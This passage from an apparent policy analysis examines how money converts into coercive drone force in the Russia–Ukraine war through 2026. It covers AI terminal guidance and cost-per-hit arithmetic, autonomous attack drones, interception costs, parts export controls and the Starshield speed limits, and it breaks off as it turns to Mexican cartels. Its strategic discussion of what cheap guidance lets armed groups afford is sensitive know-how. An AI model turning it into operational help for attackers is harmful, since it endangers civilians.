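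Long-range strikes do not cancel out in this way. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025, or about 4,500 a month. In March 2026 it launched about 6,500 one-way attack drones, according to the UK government. Zelensky says captured documents show that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). That is nearly twice the value of all the drones Ukraine's industry made in 2025. Each year of spending lets each side do more damage to the other, but by late 2026 neither had made the other give in.

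## Whether AI and robots replace trained people

Ukraine can turn money into drones quickly, but building good crews takes longer. If software could do the skilled part of a crew's work, a group with money but no veterans would get far more force for each dollar. By December 2026 software could do some of this work well, but most of the evidence concerns the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight.

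### What a crew does and what software can take over

The pilot of an FPV drone flies it by hand while other crew members find targets and prepare explosives. FPV drones don't steady themselves in the air as ordinary camera drones do, and the signal can lag by two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Hills and buildings can also block the radio link, and Russian units protect valuable equipment with small jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control just before the drone hits.

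Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem by steering the drone into a target that the pilot has marked. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports that the Ukrainian TFL-1 module steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative puts the module's price at $150 to $620. Pilots say such guidance helps. One told Reuters that without it he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

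Other programs help earlier in the flight by navigating without satellites or recognising targets. By early 2025, recognition software typically worked from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. A few drones also choose their own targets.

The software has weaknesses that a good pilot doesn't have. The KSE Institute reports that early modules often lose a vehicle that passes behind an obstacle and treat it as a new object when it reappears. Drone operators told CSIS that a software-guided drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point.

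### What a hit costs

The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. If a $400 drone hits 20 per cent of the time, each hit costs $2,000. If a $300 module raises the hit rate to 60 per cent, the drone costs $700 and each hit costs about $1,170. Both hit rates are invented. The module raises the drone's price by 75 per cent, so it saves money only if the hit rate rises proportionally more, from 20 per cent to above 35 per cent.

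The real improvement may be larger. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. People from several military organisations and companies put the rate with guidance at 70 to 80 per cent. The table applies these rates to a $400 drone and uses the lowest and highest prices for the TFL-1.

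| Crew and equipment | Reported hit rate | Price of each drone | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most crews, no guidance | 10–15% | $400 | $2,670–$4,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | 30–50% | $400 | $800–$1,330 |
| With a $150 module | 70–80% | $550 | $690–$790 |
| With a $620 module | 70–80% | $1,020 | $1,280–$1,460 |

For most crews, guidance cuts the cost of a hit by between a half and five-sixths. A highly skilled pilot saves much less and may pay more per hit with the expensive module. Guidance is therefore worth most to groups without such pilots, as we would expect if software were lowering the skill threshold.

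Guidance helps even more when crews are scarcer than money. A team that flies 1,000 drones a year would get 100 to 150 hits without guidance, at the ordinary rate, and 700 to 800 with it, or roughly five to eight times as many. A small armed group that trusts only a few people to fly its drones would benefit a lot.

The guided hit rate is less certain than the unguided one. Both come from interviews, not a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Some of the people who gave the guided figure worked for companies with an interest in selling guided drones. Ukraine also had few guided drones at the time, so commanders may have given them to their best crews or saved them for easy targets.

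It is also unclear which flights the 70 to 80 per cent covers. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes on the way or never finds a target. If only half of all drones get close enough to lock on to something, even perfect guidance would produce a hit rate of 50 per cent. A $700 drone would then cost $1,400 per hit. That is still much less than most crews spend per hit without guidance, but more than the $800 spent by a highly skilled pilot who hits half the time with a $400 drone.

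CSIS also reports that guided missions can often succeed with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. At $700 for a guided drone and $400 for an unguided one, the drones for each target would cost $700 to $1,400 instead of $3,200 to $3,600. The drone counts fit the reported hit rates, but they come from the same set of interviews, so they are weak confirmation.

### From makers' claims to common use

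In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share, but according to Trench Art, FPV drones began to receive the software on a large scale in 2025, and the middle-range drones that attack supply roads followed in 2026.

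Makers seem to have claimed abilities that most units did not yet have. In March 2025, CSIS described a widely used Ukrainian system as able to hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Six months later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. But by the spring of 2026, Trench Art reports, middle-range drones with AI targeting were relentlessly attacking Russian convoys. The claim may have been true of a few drones in good conditions a year before it was true of many, which is a reason to distrust the dates in such claims more than the abilities they describe.

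Russia has put guidance into some of its cheapest weapons. The Molniya is a fixed-wing attack drone whose basic version reportedly cost about $300. All the versions Russia now mass-produces have simple terminal guidance as standard, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). The software follows any moving object the operator has marked, as long as it stands out from the background, but can't identify what the object is. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with some 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

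If even a very cheap drone can have guidance, a group that can afford one drone can probably afford a guided one, so the software does not create a new price threshold that only rich buyers can meet.

### How far autonomy had come by December 2026

A drone with terminal guidance still attacks a target that a person has chosen. A fully autonomous drone finds, selects and attacks a target by itself, so it needs neither a pilot nor a link that the enemy could jam.

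Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, and CSIS concludes that it has "likely" fielded one. Ukrainian specialists found modems in the V2U attack drones they recovered in June and July 2025, so an operator might have been able to communicate with them. The V2Us recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they carried a computer powerful enough to recognise objects in video.

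It is harder to tell how well the V2U chooses targets. In May 2025 a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones chose their target as a group. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

Groups of six or seven V2Us have also flown in formation and regrouped after losing a member. CSIS infers that they may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings. Another Russian manufacturer, Kronshtadt, has promoted software for controlling swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that anyone had used it in combat.

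On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered attack drones, almost all of them at Kyiv. Ukrainian authorities and EU officials said the day's attacks on the city killed 10 people and injured more than 50, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). Most of the drones appeared to be Geran-5s, which fly much like cruise missiles.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the drones that struck Kyiv used autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. Steering to a chosen building without satellites is much easier than deciding which building to attack. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelensky on technology, said that drones knocked off target now strike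 wherever they are and that jamming cannot redirect them.

If an attacker wants to terrify a whole city, a drone that hits the wrong building still causes much of the intended fear. Such a drone is less useful for making a particular person obey. If a shopkeeper pays a gang that threatened him and its drone hits the shop anyway, the next shopkeeper has no reason to pay. This kind of threat needs someone who can choose the target and call off the attack.

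Russia's engineers may still be working on the guidance. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using the daytime attacks on Kyiv partly to test and adjust its AI guidance, and is using civilians' videos to see what the drones hit. If so, each raid involves fewer pilots but more people to study the results.

Most drones in Ukraine still rely on a person to navigate, confirm the target or make the final decision to attack, according to Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control*.

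### What still takes people

CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use automatic guidance in 30 minutes to a day. Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer network that has trained thousands of people to use drones, typically runs courses of two to three months. The shorter time covers only one function, while Archangel's students also learn counter-drone tactics and how to use new technology in combat. Software may remove the hardest flying from a course like Archangel's, but most of the training would remain. A recruit who can lock on to a truck still has to learn where to launch from and how to avoid the enemy's drones.

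Long-range attacks need less piloting and more planning. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone, has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that he usually receives a 15-to-20-page plan, written by people he does not know, that describes the mission minute by minute. A route for this kind of drone usually has more than 1,000 points, chosen to avoid Russian air defences. In early 2025, the Lyutyi's final approach was also mainly manual.

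Much of this planning is desk work, and AI could well take over a good part of it. But a program would still need satellite images, radar data and reports on the target, some of which Ukraine gets from its allies. A cartel attacking an undefended house in the next town needs hardly any of this. The more heavily a target is defended, the more the attacker needs an intelligence service, and cheaper guidance does little to reduce that need.

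Software also needs maintenance. Engineers have to keep retraining recognition programs because soldiers use decoys and camouflage to fool them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* made a similar point in June 2025 about drones that move to new or complex surroundings. Radio equipment becomes outdated quickly too. The KSE Institute reports that when drones began using a new frequency band, new Ukrainian jammers reached the front within two to three months.

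If a group buys guidance modules only once, they are therefore likely to become less effective over time. Instead of hiring engineers, the group could make up for its lack of skill by paying the maker for regular updates. Against an enemy that does not adapt, such as a small police force with no jammers, it might not need updates for years.

Someone also has to repair the drones and adapt the software to new types of drone. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that each adaptation of its system takes between several weeks and a month. That delay matters little to a country that buys 100,000 drones of one type, but it is a serious problem for a gang that buys whatever is available each month.

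### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, or about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The figures come from the e-Points reward scheme, so units have a good reason to log every trip.

The vast majority of these missions were simple supply runs. If that means nine in ten, only about 3,000 missions in October were for other work, such as evacuating the wounded, scouting, laying and clearing mines, launching drones and combat. The KSE Institute estimates that machines for supply and similar work also made up most of Ukraine's robot market in 2025, at 61 per cent by value. Sales of armed robots built for repeated use grew by only 19 per cent that year, while the whole market grew almost sixfold.

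Supply robots became necessary because FPV drones made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Much of the increase in robot missions therefore replaces deliveries the army used to make by truck. The robots save lives and keep positions supplied, but the increase in missions does not show that Ukraine's coercive power has grown in proportion. An armed group whose enemy has few drones could keep using pickup trucks.

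The robots have not reduced the number of soldiers either. The KSE Institute says that soldiers now operate machines from cover instead of exposing themselves to fire. A supply robot usually has a remote operator and a scout drone watching it, so a delivery that once took one driver may now take two people. That is worthwhile for an army that is losing drivers, but less so for a warlord who wants to pay fewer men.

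Robots have carried out attacks without infantry. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones to destroy Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns. CSIS reports that people steered all the machines remotely, so the operation still needed soldiers, though it kept them out of danger.

Holding ground is harder because the robots have to stay there. In March 2026 the KSE Institute wrote that armed robots were not yet widely used, partly because existing models did not fully meet front-line units' needs for mobility, protection and ease of use. The use of armed robots has since grown, according to the Hoover Institution. A robot with a machine gun can keep enemy soldiers out of a trench, but it is much less able to govern a village, where someone has to question people, settle disputes and collect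 money.

### Rubicon and ordinary units

Russia's experience suggests that some units perform clearly better than others with similar drones, which we would not expect if software had replaced most of the skill in drone warfare. In August 2024 Russia's defence ministry set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, which is both an elite combat unit and a training centre. The ministry drew partly on existing elite volunteer formations, so Rubicon started with experienced operators and tactics they had already tested.

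Ukrainian units soon reported abrupt changes in Russian tactics and better coordination, according to CSIS. Rubicon's crews concentrated on the equipment and supplies that kept Ukraine's drones flying. They intercepted heavy bombers and attacked antennas and satellite terminals. An antenna may be worth less than a tank, but destroying it can leave several drone crews unable to work. Terminal guidance makes the antenna easier to hit, but someone first has to realise that it is worth attacking and locate it.

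Rubicon's hit rate does not isolate the effect of organisation, because an elite unit with the ministry's backing probably gets better equipment as well as better people. CSIS does not compare Rubicon with an ordinary unit using the same drones. Comparisons between Ukraine's specialist drone branch and the rest of its army have the same problem.

Rubicon's operators have spread its methods by travelling to different parts of the front to set up local drone schools and teach new tactics. CSIS cites reports that some other Russian soldiers, serving on contract, receive only three weeks of training in total before joining front-line operations. A better module could help such a soldier hit a truck, but it would not teach his commander to choose antennas as targets.

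A few experienced instructors could teach an armed group's crews and choose its targets, so the group would not need anything as large as Rubicon. Software would make each instructor more valuable, because students would need less time to learn to fly.

Russia does not seem to expect software to replace its drone crews soon. It is expanding drone courses in schools and universities and expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, although that number includes civilian jobs.

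## Whether defenders and suppliers can bring the steps back

A group with drones and people to fly them can still gain very little from spending more, because its enemy may learn to shoot the drones down or a company it depends on may cut off a service. Both happened over Ukraine in late 2026. Ukraine became much better at stopping Russia's newest drones, while speed limits on an American satellite network disabled some of Ukraine's own drones.

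### What it costs to stop a drone

The table shows what it costs a defender to stop an attack. The prices for interceptor drones are recent Ukrainian ones. The others are approximate figures from 2024 and 2025 and may now be too low.

| Defence | Rough cost of one shot | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | scarce, and needed against ballistic missiles |
| Fighter jet's air-to-air missile | $500,000 to over $1 million | needs a jet and a pilot |
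| Laser-guided rocket | $25,000–$40,000 | short range |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500–$5,000 | needs a crew and enough speed |
| Anti-aircraft gun | hundreds to a few thousand dollars a burst | range of a few kilometres |
| Laser | under $20 | needs clear air, and each system costs millions |
| Jammer | almost nothing | useless against a drone that needs no signal |

A $4,000 interceptor drone that hits half the time costs $8,000 per kill. If it destroys a $70,000 Shahed, the attacker loses almost nine times what the defender spends. A $500,000 missile that hits 80 per cent of the time costs $625,000 per kill, and now the defender spends about nine times as much as the attacker loses. (Both hit rates are invented.)

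This comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Half a million dollars may be a reasonable price for saving a large transformer in winter, provided the defender has a missile to fire. The comparison also makes jammers and lasers look cheaper than they are, because nearly all of their cost comes before the first shot.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that the country now intercepts 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary, propeller-driven Shaheds, depending on the weather (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At 95 per cent, one drone in 20 arrives, so the attacker spends $1.4 million for each one that gets through. At 99 per cent, that rises to $7 million.

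As long as the interception rate stays the same, the defence raises the price of force without creating a strict threshold. But it weakens a threat more than it weakens a long bombardment. A group with $1 million could buy 14 Shaheds, and against a 95 per cent defence it would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, so a mayor might reasonably risk defying the threat.

### Attacking one site and defending fifty

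Suppose a country has 50 electrical substations and puts ten interceptor drones at each. At $3,000 apiece, the 500 interceptors cost $1.5 million. An attacker sends 60 Shaheds at one substation. Even if every interceptor there destroys a drone, 50 get through, and the attacker has lost $700,000 worth of drones to the defence. Each Shahed cost about 23 times as much as an interceptor, but the country's full stock of interceptors cost more than twice as much as the ten Shaheds they destroyed. The other 490 interceptors are still available for the next raid, but the attacker can choose a different target for that raid.

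How much each additional defence helps depends on what the attacker wants. A blackmailer who needs to destroy only one substation to be believed can look for an undefended one, so protecting 49 of the 50 achieves little until the defender protects the last one too. An army trying to black out the whole country has to hit many substations, so each one the defender protects makes the attack harder, and the defender can start with the most valuable sites. The steps are therefore sharpest against small, coercive attacks, the kind an armed group is most likely to make.

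A defender can avoid equipping every site by stopping drones before they get near any of them. Moscow has several rings of air defence. The newsletter Events in Ukraine reports that a Ukrainian analyst logged about 1,500 shoot-downs around the city, some 93 per cent of them at the two outer lines. The sample leaves out drones that nobody shot down, so it doesn't show how many got through. The newsletter also cites the Moscow mayor's figures for July, when 6,225 drones flew towards the region and defenders shot down 780 of them on the near approaches, which means at least one in eight got past the outer defences.

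A ring of this kind protects everything inside it, but a group of villages could not buy a tenth of one. Even Russia cannot put one around every refinery, which is why Ukraine's strikes outside such rings have done so much damage.

### The contest over jet-powered drones

Once Ukraine could stop most propeller-driven Shaheds, Russia turned to faster, jet-powered ones. It launched about 530 of them in August 2026 and more than 2,730 in September. In mid-November, Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, forecast up to 6,500 for that month, based on the rate of attacks so far (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

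Speed matters because the curve of the earth limits how far away a radar can detect a drone, so a faster drone leaves defenders less time to respond. The maximum distance is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the drone in metres. A radar on a five-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 50 metres from about 38 kilometres away. An ordinary Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour. Katola (2026) reports in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* that the Geran-5, one of Russia's jet-powered models, can reach 600 kilometres an hour.

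| Attacking drone | Time from detection to arrival at the radar | Distance an interceptor covers at 320 km/h | Distance at 160 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shahed, 180 km/h | 13 minutes | 68 km | 34 km |
| Jet-powered drone, 600 km/h | 4 minutes | 20 km | 10 km |

These distances are overestimates because they assume that a crew launches at once. Even so, they show that one interceptor team can protect a much smaller area against a jet-powered target, so a defender needs more than three times as many teams along the same line. An interceptor slower than its target also gets only one chance, because it cannot catch up after a miss.

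A higher radar gives more warning. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) lists mountains, tall masts and aircraft as ways to raise one. The radar in this example would detect the same drone from 70 kilometres if it were on a 100-metre mast, which nearly doubles the warning time. Many defenders can afford masts but not radar aircraft.

Ukraine intercepted about 55 per cent of the jet-powered drones in September and, according to Drapatyi, was stopping at least 80 per cent by 6 December. But the number that got past may not have fallen. In September, about 1,230 of 2,730 drones escaped interception. If Russia launched the 6,500 forecast for November and Ukraine stopped 80 per cent, 1,300 escaped. The improvement still made the campaign more expensive, because Russia needed more than twice as many drones to get about the same number past the defences.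 Some of the drones that escaped interception may have crashed or missed.

Russia's choice makes sense even if the new drones cost far more than the old ones. One in five jet-powered drones gets past defences, compared with at most one in 20 ordinary Shaheds. The jet-powered model therefore costs less per hit as long as its price is less than four times as high, or less than $280,000 if an ordinary Shahed costs $70,000. Calcara and colleagues argued in 2022 that a cheap drone needs better technology to survive good defences, which makes it less expendable. Russia seems to have accepted that trade-off, and it can still afford thousands a month. An armed group with $1 million probably could not afford a useful number.

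The drones that got through did serious damage, and Drapatyi called this remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation". President Zelensky blamed them for successful attacks on electrical substations. On 16 November Russia launched 158 long-range drones, 77 of them jet-powered, and strikes on the energy system cut power in six regions. The United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025, although missiles, glide bombs and FPV drones also contributed to the increase. But the damage had not made Ukraine give in. On the night before the power cuts, Ukraine launched what appears to have been its largest drone attack on Russia, which claimed to have intercepted 1,336 drones.

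### Who can afford the defence that works

Drapatyi says F-16 fighter jets shoot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones. He may have meant 40 per cent of those Russia launches or 40 per cent of those Ukraine shoots down. If Ukraine lost its F-16s and had nothing to replace them, its interception rate would fall from 80 per cent to about 40 per cent on the first reading, or 48 per cent on the second.

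At 6,500 drones a month, the F-16s might have to destroy as many as 2,600. Using one $500,000 missile per drone would cost $1.3 billion a month, about a quarter of Ukraine's average monthly defence budget in 2025. Using $30,000 rockets instead would cost $78 million, a serious expense but one Ukraine could afford, unlike the missiles. Drapatyi also said that Ukraine had trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for its F-16s and its Soviet-designed MiGs.

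Ukraine is trying to use cheaper weapons for more of its air defense. Kryzhanivska reported that it offers units five times the usual reward points for shooting down a jet-powered drone, and that one of its lasers, the Blysk, has destroyed its first such drone. One success is little evidence of how often a laser will work in cloud or rain, but a working laser would mostly remove the cost of ammunition. The defender would still have to buy one for every place it wanted to protect.

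So far, only a state can afford a good defence against fast, long-range drones, and Ukraine needs other states to supply part of it. Defence against slower, short-range drones is much cheaper. A police force could put nets over a courtyard, train officers to use shotguns and buy a small jammer for each station. If this cost $20,000 a station, 500 stations would cost $10 million. A national government could find that money, as Myanmar's army did when it adapted to rebel drones, but a single town near a hostile cartel might not. Jammers would also be useless once the cartel bought fibre-optic drones.

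A cartel or militia that holds territory also has to defend its camps, vehicles and leaders against government air attacks. Calcara and colleagues note that rebels and insurgents have obtained more surface-to-air missiles, which makes large, slow drones more vulnerable even in poor countries. No armed group has fighter jets to chase fast drones. Because air defence is expensive, a group could be able to buy enough force to threaten a town but not enough to protect its own base.

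Calcara and colleagues point out that the AI and data processing that could guide a swarm also help defenders detect and track one. Defenders need sensors as well as software to do this, so the technology favours whoever already owns a network of radars.

### Where the parts come from

An FPV drone needs four motors, a battery, a camera, several circuit boards and a frame. Almost anyone can make the frame, but China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth motors. A few companies, mostly in East Asia, make the camera sensors and many of the chips. Fibre-optic drones also need long reels of optical fibre, whose price has risen sharply.

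China has used this position to restrict supply. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for certain drone engines, communications equipment and other parts, and in September 2024 it extended the controls and prohibited exports of any civilian drone meant for military use. The following month it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Skydio bought its batteries from China and had to limit customers to one battery per drone, because even with plenty of money it could not quickly buy them elsewhere.

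The controls have not stopped drone forces from growing, however. Ukraine made at least five times as many military drones in 2025 as in 2023. It might have made more, or paid less, without the controls, but traders in third countries can resell many of the parts.

If suppliers raise the price of parts, the same money buys fewer drones, but the number of drones still rises smoothly with spending. Suppose the imported parts in a $400 drone cost $300 and their price doubles. The drone then costs $700, and $100,000 buys 142 drones instead of 250. More money stops buying more drones only when a necessary part becomes unavailable at any reasonable price.

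Suppliers can cut off large buyers of drone parts more easily than small ones. Ukraine's 3 million FPV drones in 2025 needed 12 million motors, and no exporter could miss orders of that size. A gang that wants 200 drones needs only 800 motors, which fit in a few boxes. By contrast, a small buyer of helicopters needed as many permits as a large one. With drone parts, permission may matter much less to a gang than to anyone trying to build an army.

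Large buyers also have more ways to respond. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said it had built from Ukrainian components. Factories can wind motors, assemble circuit boards and make cameras locally once they have enough orders, but they usually still import the magnets, battery cells and chips. Local production therefore moves the dependence further up the supply chain, where a buyer may have more suppliers to choose from but still needs some of them.

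### How Ukraine lost its satellite link

Ukraine relies on two satellite services run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Starlink, the commercial service, carries much of the army's communications. Ukraine uses Starshield, the military version, through an agreement with the US government. It lets pilots control drones far beyond the range of an ordinary radio. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that Ukrainian crews use Starshield to steer interceptors into jet-powered drones and to attack depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

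SpaceX can set a maximum speed at which a terminal will work, which disconnects a fast drone but leaves a soldier in a trench online. Earlier in 2026 such a limit helped Ukraine. After Russia put Starlink terminals on its Molniya drones, SpaceX set a limit of 75 kilometres an hour for terminals over Ukraine, Tech Newsday reported in *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks*. Ukraine also needed permission for some of its own uses. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that in August Ukraine was seeking President Trump's help to use Starlink against targets inside Russia.

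On the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection. By 15 October they worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions (ABC News, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026). On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry recorded stable links above 400 kilometres an hour and announced that full service was back (Ravid, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, 2026).

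Accounts conflict over who ordered the October limit. Sources told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). A senior US official denied that Trump had asked for it, and the White House spoke of a "technical malfunction". Sources told CBS News that the decision was Musk's (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). Trump said, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" (Arhirova, 2026, *'It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon'*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that the administration was involved and pointed to the terms of service (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*).

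Musk at first referred questions to the Pentagon. After the service returned, he wrote, "We simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). He said SpaceX had closed a gap that let Ukrainian troops use the civilian service for drone strikes. According to PBS, Serhii Beskrestnov, Zelensky's technology adviser, replied that older restrictions on the civilian service already made this impossible.

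The problem returned in November. On the 12th, a Ukrainian official told Axios that restrictions had begun three days earlier. The official described "10% limitations" on the first day and 50 per cent on the second, and said that by the third "100% of the missions fail". A Ukrainian diplomat said the system shut down when a drone flew faster than 100 miles (160 kilometres) an hour. Zelensky said units had recorded disruptions along the whole front line and in occupied areas, and called them systematic speed restrictions. Ravid (2026) reported in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* that neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon had yet given Ukraine an explanation.

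SpaceX then answered, "There has been no change." Zelensky said the company had blamed any trouble on a technical issue, which he did not believe. When a reporter asked Trump about it on 16 November, he said he had not heard of new limits, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine's Reported Starshield Limits* (2026). US senators were seeking records of how the government and SpaceX had managed Ukraine's access. Katola reports that senior Ukrainian officials saw the cap as pressure during peace talks. The cap had begun shortly before Trump's envoys met Vladimir Putin.

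Two Ukrainian military sources told Myronyshena (2026) that by late November the Starshield speed limit applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). One of them said it had badly affected middle-range drones such as the FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kilograms of explosives. Some missions lost very large numbers of drones, and commanders cancelled others. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that on 2 December NATO still could not say who had set the limit, while Musk maintained that he had restricted only Starlink.

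The 100 per cent figure comes from one unnamed official and covers only missions that relied on Starshield. It cannot cover every drone flight in Ukraine, because most FPV drones use a radio or a fibre-optic cable. Drones flying below the speed limit should also have kept their connection. Later reports of heavy losses on some missions suggest that commanders could still attempt others. Even on this narrower reading, a country that spends billions of dollars a year on drones lost most of its use of an important type within three days, and no payment to its drone makers could have restored it.

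### Working around a lost service

A supplier can take away a capability and still fail to make its customer obey. If someone in Washington did mean to coerce Ukraine, the results were poor. Zelensky believed that Trump and Musk were punishing him for refusing to stop strikes on Russian oil refineries. According to Cook, Ukraine resumed those strikes on 15 October, a day after the first cut-off. Long-range drones can follow a preset route without a live link, so the limit did not affect the weapon Ukraine would have been using to defy the White House.

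Ukraine's air defence also improved despite the November limit. Ukraine shot down 55 per cent of jet-powered drones in September, before any Starshield limit, and at least 80 per cent in early December. This happened even though the limit should have made interceptor drones less useful, and Zelensky blamed it for successful attacks on substations. The Institute for the Study of War expected the restrictions to put more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles, which fits with the large part the F-16s now play. Ukraine seems to have partly replaced a cheap defence with an expensive one, which a poorer force could not have done.

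Paying more might restore some lost services. In October Beskrestnov said Kyiv was discussing an end to the speed cap or a switch to a more expensive package designed for aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026). Even the US military may have little bargaining power. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink* cites a Reuters report that the monthly cost of connecting one American LUCAS attack drone rose from $5,000 to $25,000 after SpaceX demanded a switch from Starlink to Starshield. That increase would add $20 million a month for 1,000 drones. The Pentagon has disputed the story.

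Building a replacement for Starlink takes much longer than paying SpaceX more. *Russia's Starlink copycat has failed so far but still threatens Ukraine* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that none of the 16 satellites in one batch for Russia's own network reached orbit. Ukraine plans to launch satellites on its own rockets, which it drops from aircraft at about 8,000 metres. Heise's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* reports that one test rocket crossed the 100-kilometre boundary of space and another reached 240 kilometres. But reaching that height is much easier than reaching the sideways speed of nearly 8 kilometres a second that keeps a satellite in orbit. Ukraine would then need a whole network for continuous coverage. Satellite communication therefore still has a very high threshold, even though renting it from SpaceX can make it look as if anyone can buy it by the month.

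### What suppliers can't take back

SpaceX can disconnect a terminal after selling it, but the maker of an ordinary motor cannot switch it off remotely. No one can recall open-source vision software once people have downloaded it, and a group can keep copying the program, examine how it works and train it on new pictures. The hardware it needs is also ordinary. According to Kryzhanivska, Russia's autonomous guidance systems run on widely available parts, including the Raspberry Pi 4 (a small hobbyist computer) or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

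AI can also reduce dependence on suppliers, which is a different role from the one it has in terminal guidance against jamming. A drone that can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and then recognise its target, does not need a satellite company's consent during the flight. Every cut-off makes such software more attractive. For fixed targets like fuel depots, it could replace much of what Ukraine lost over occupied territory. Interceptor crews would find it harder to do without a link, because the interceptor needs updates on the position of a target moving at 600 kilometres an hour, at least until its own camera can see it.

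A group that owns its software and a stock of parts can also keep operating for a while after a supplier cuts it off. A Ukrainian brigade that needs 2,500 FPV drones a month would use up a stockpile of 10,000 in four months. A gang that flew 50 a month would need more than 16 years to use up the same number, though its batteries would fail long before then.

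## What cartels and gangs have bought

Latin America's criminal groups are a good test of what money can buy because they are rich, already fight rivals and police, and use drones sold in ordinary shops. A gang that flies only a few drones a month is also hard to cut off from its suppliers. If force rises smoothly with spending, the richest groups should be the most capable.

### Counting bombs and counting attacks

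Two widely quoted counts of drone attacks by criminal groups in Mexico seem to contradict each other. The first is 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The second is 221 attacks in total from 2021 to 2025.

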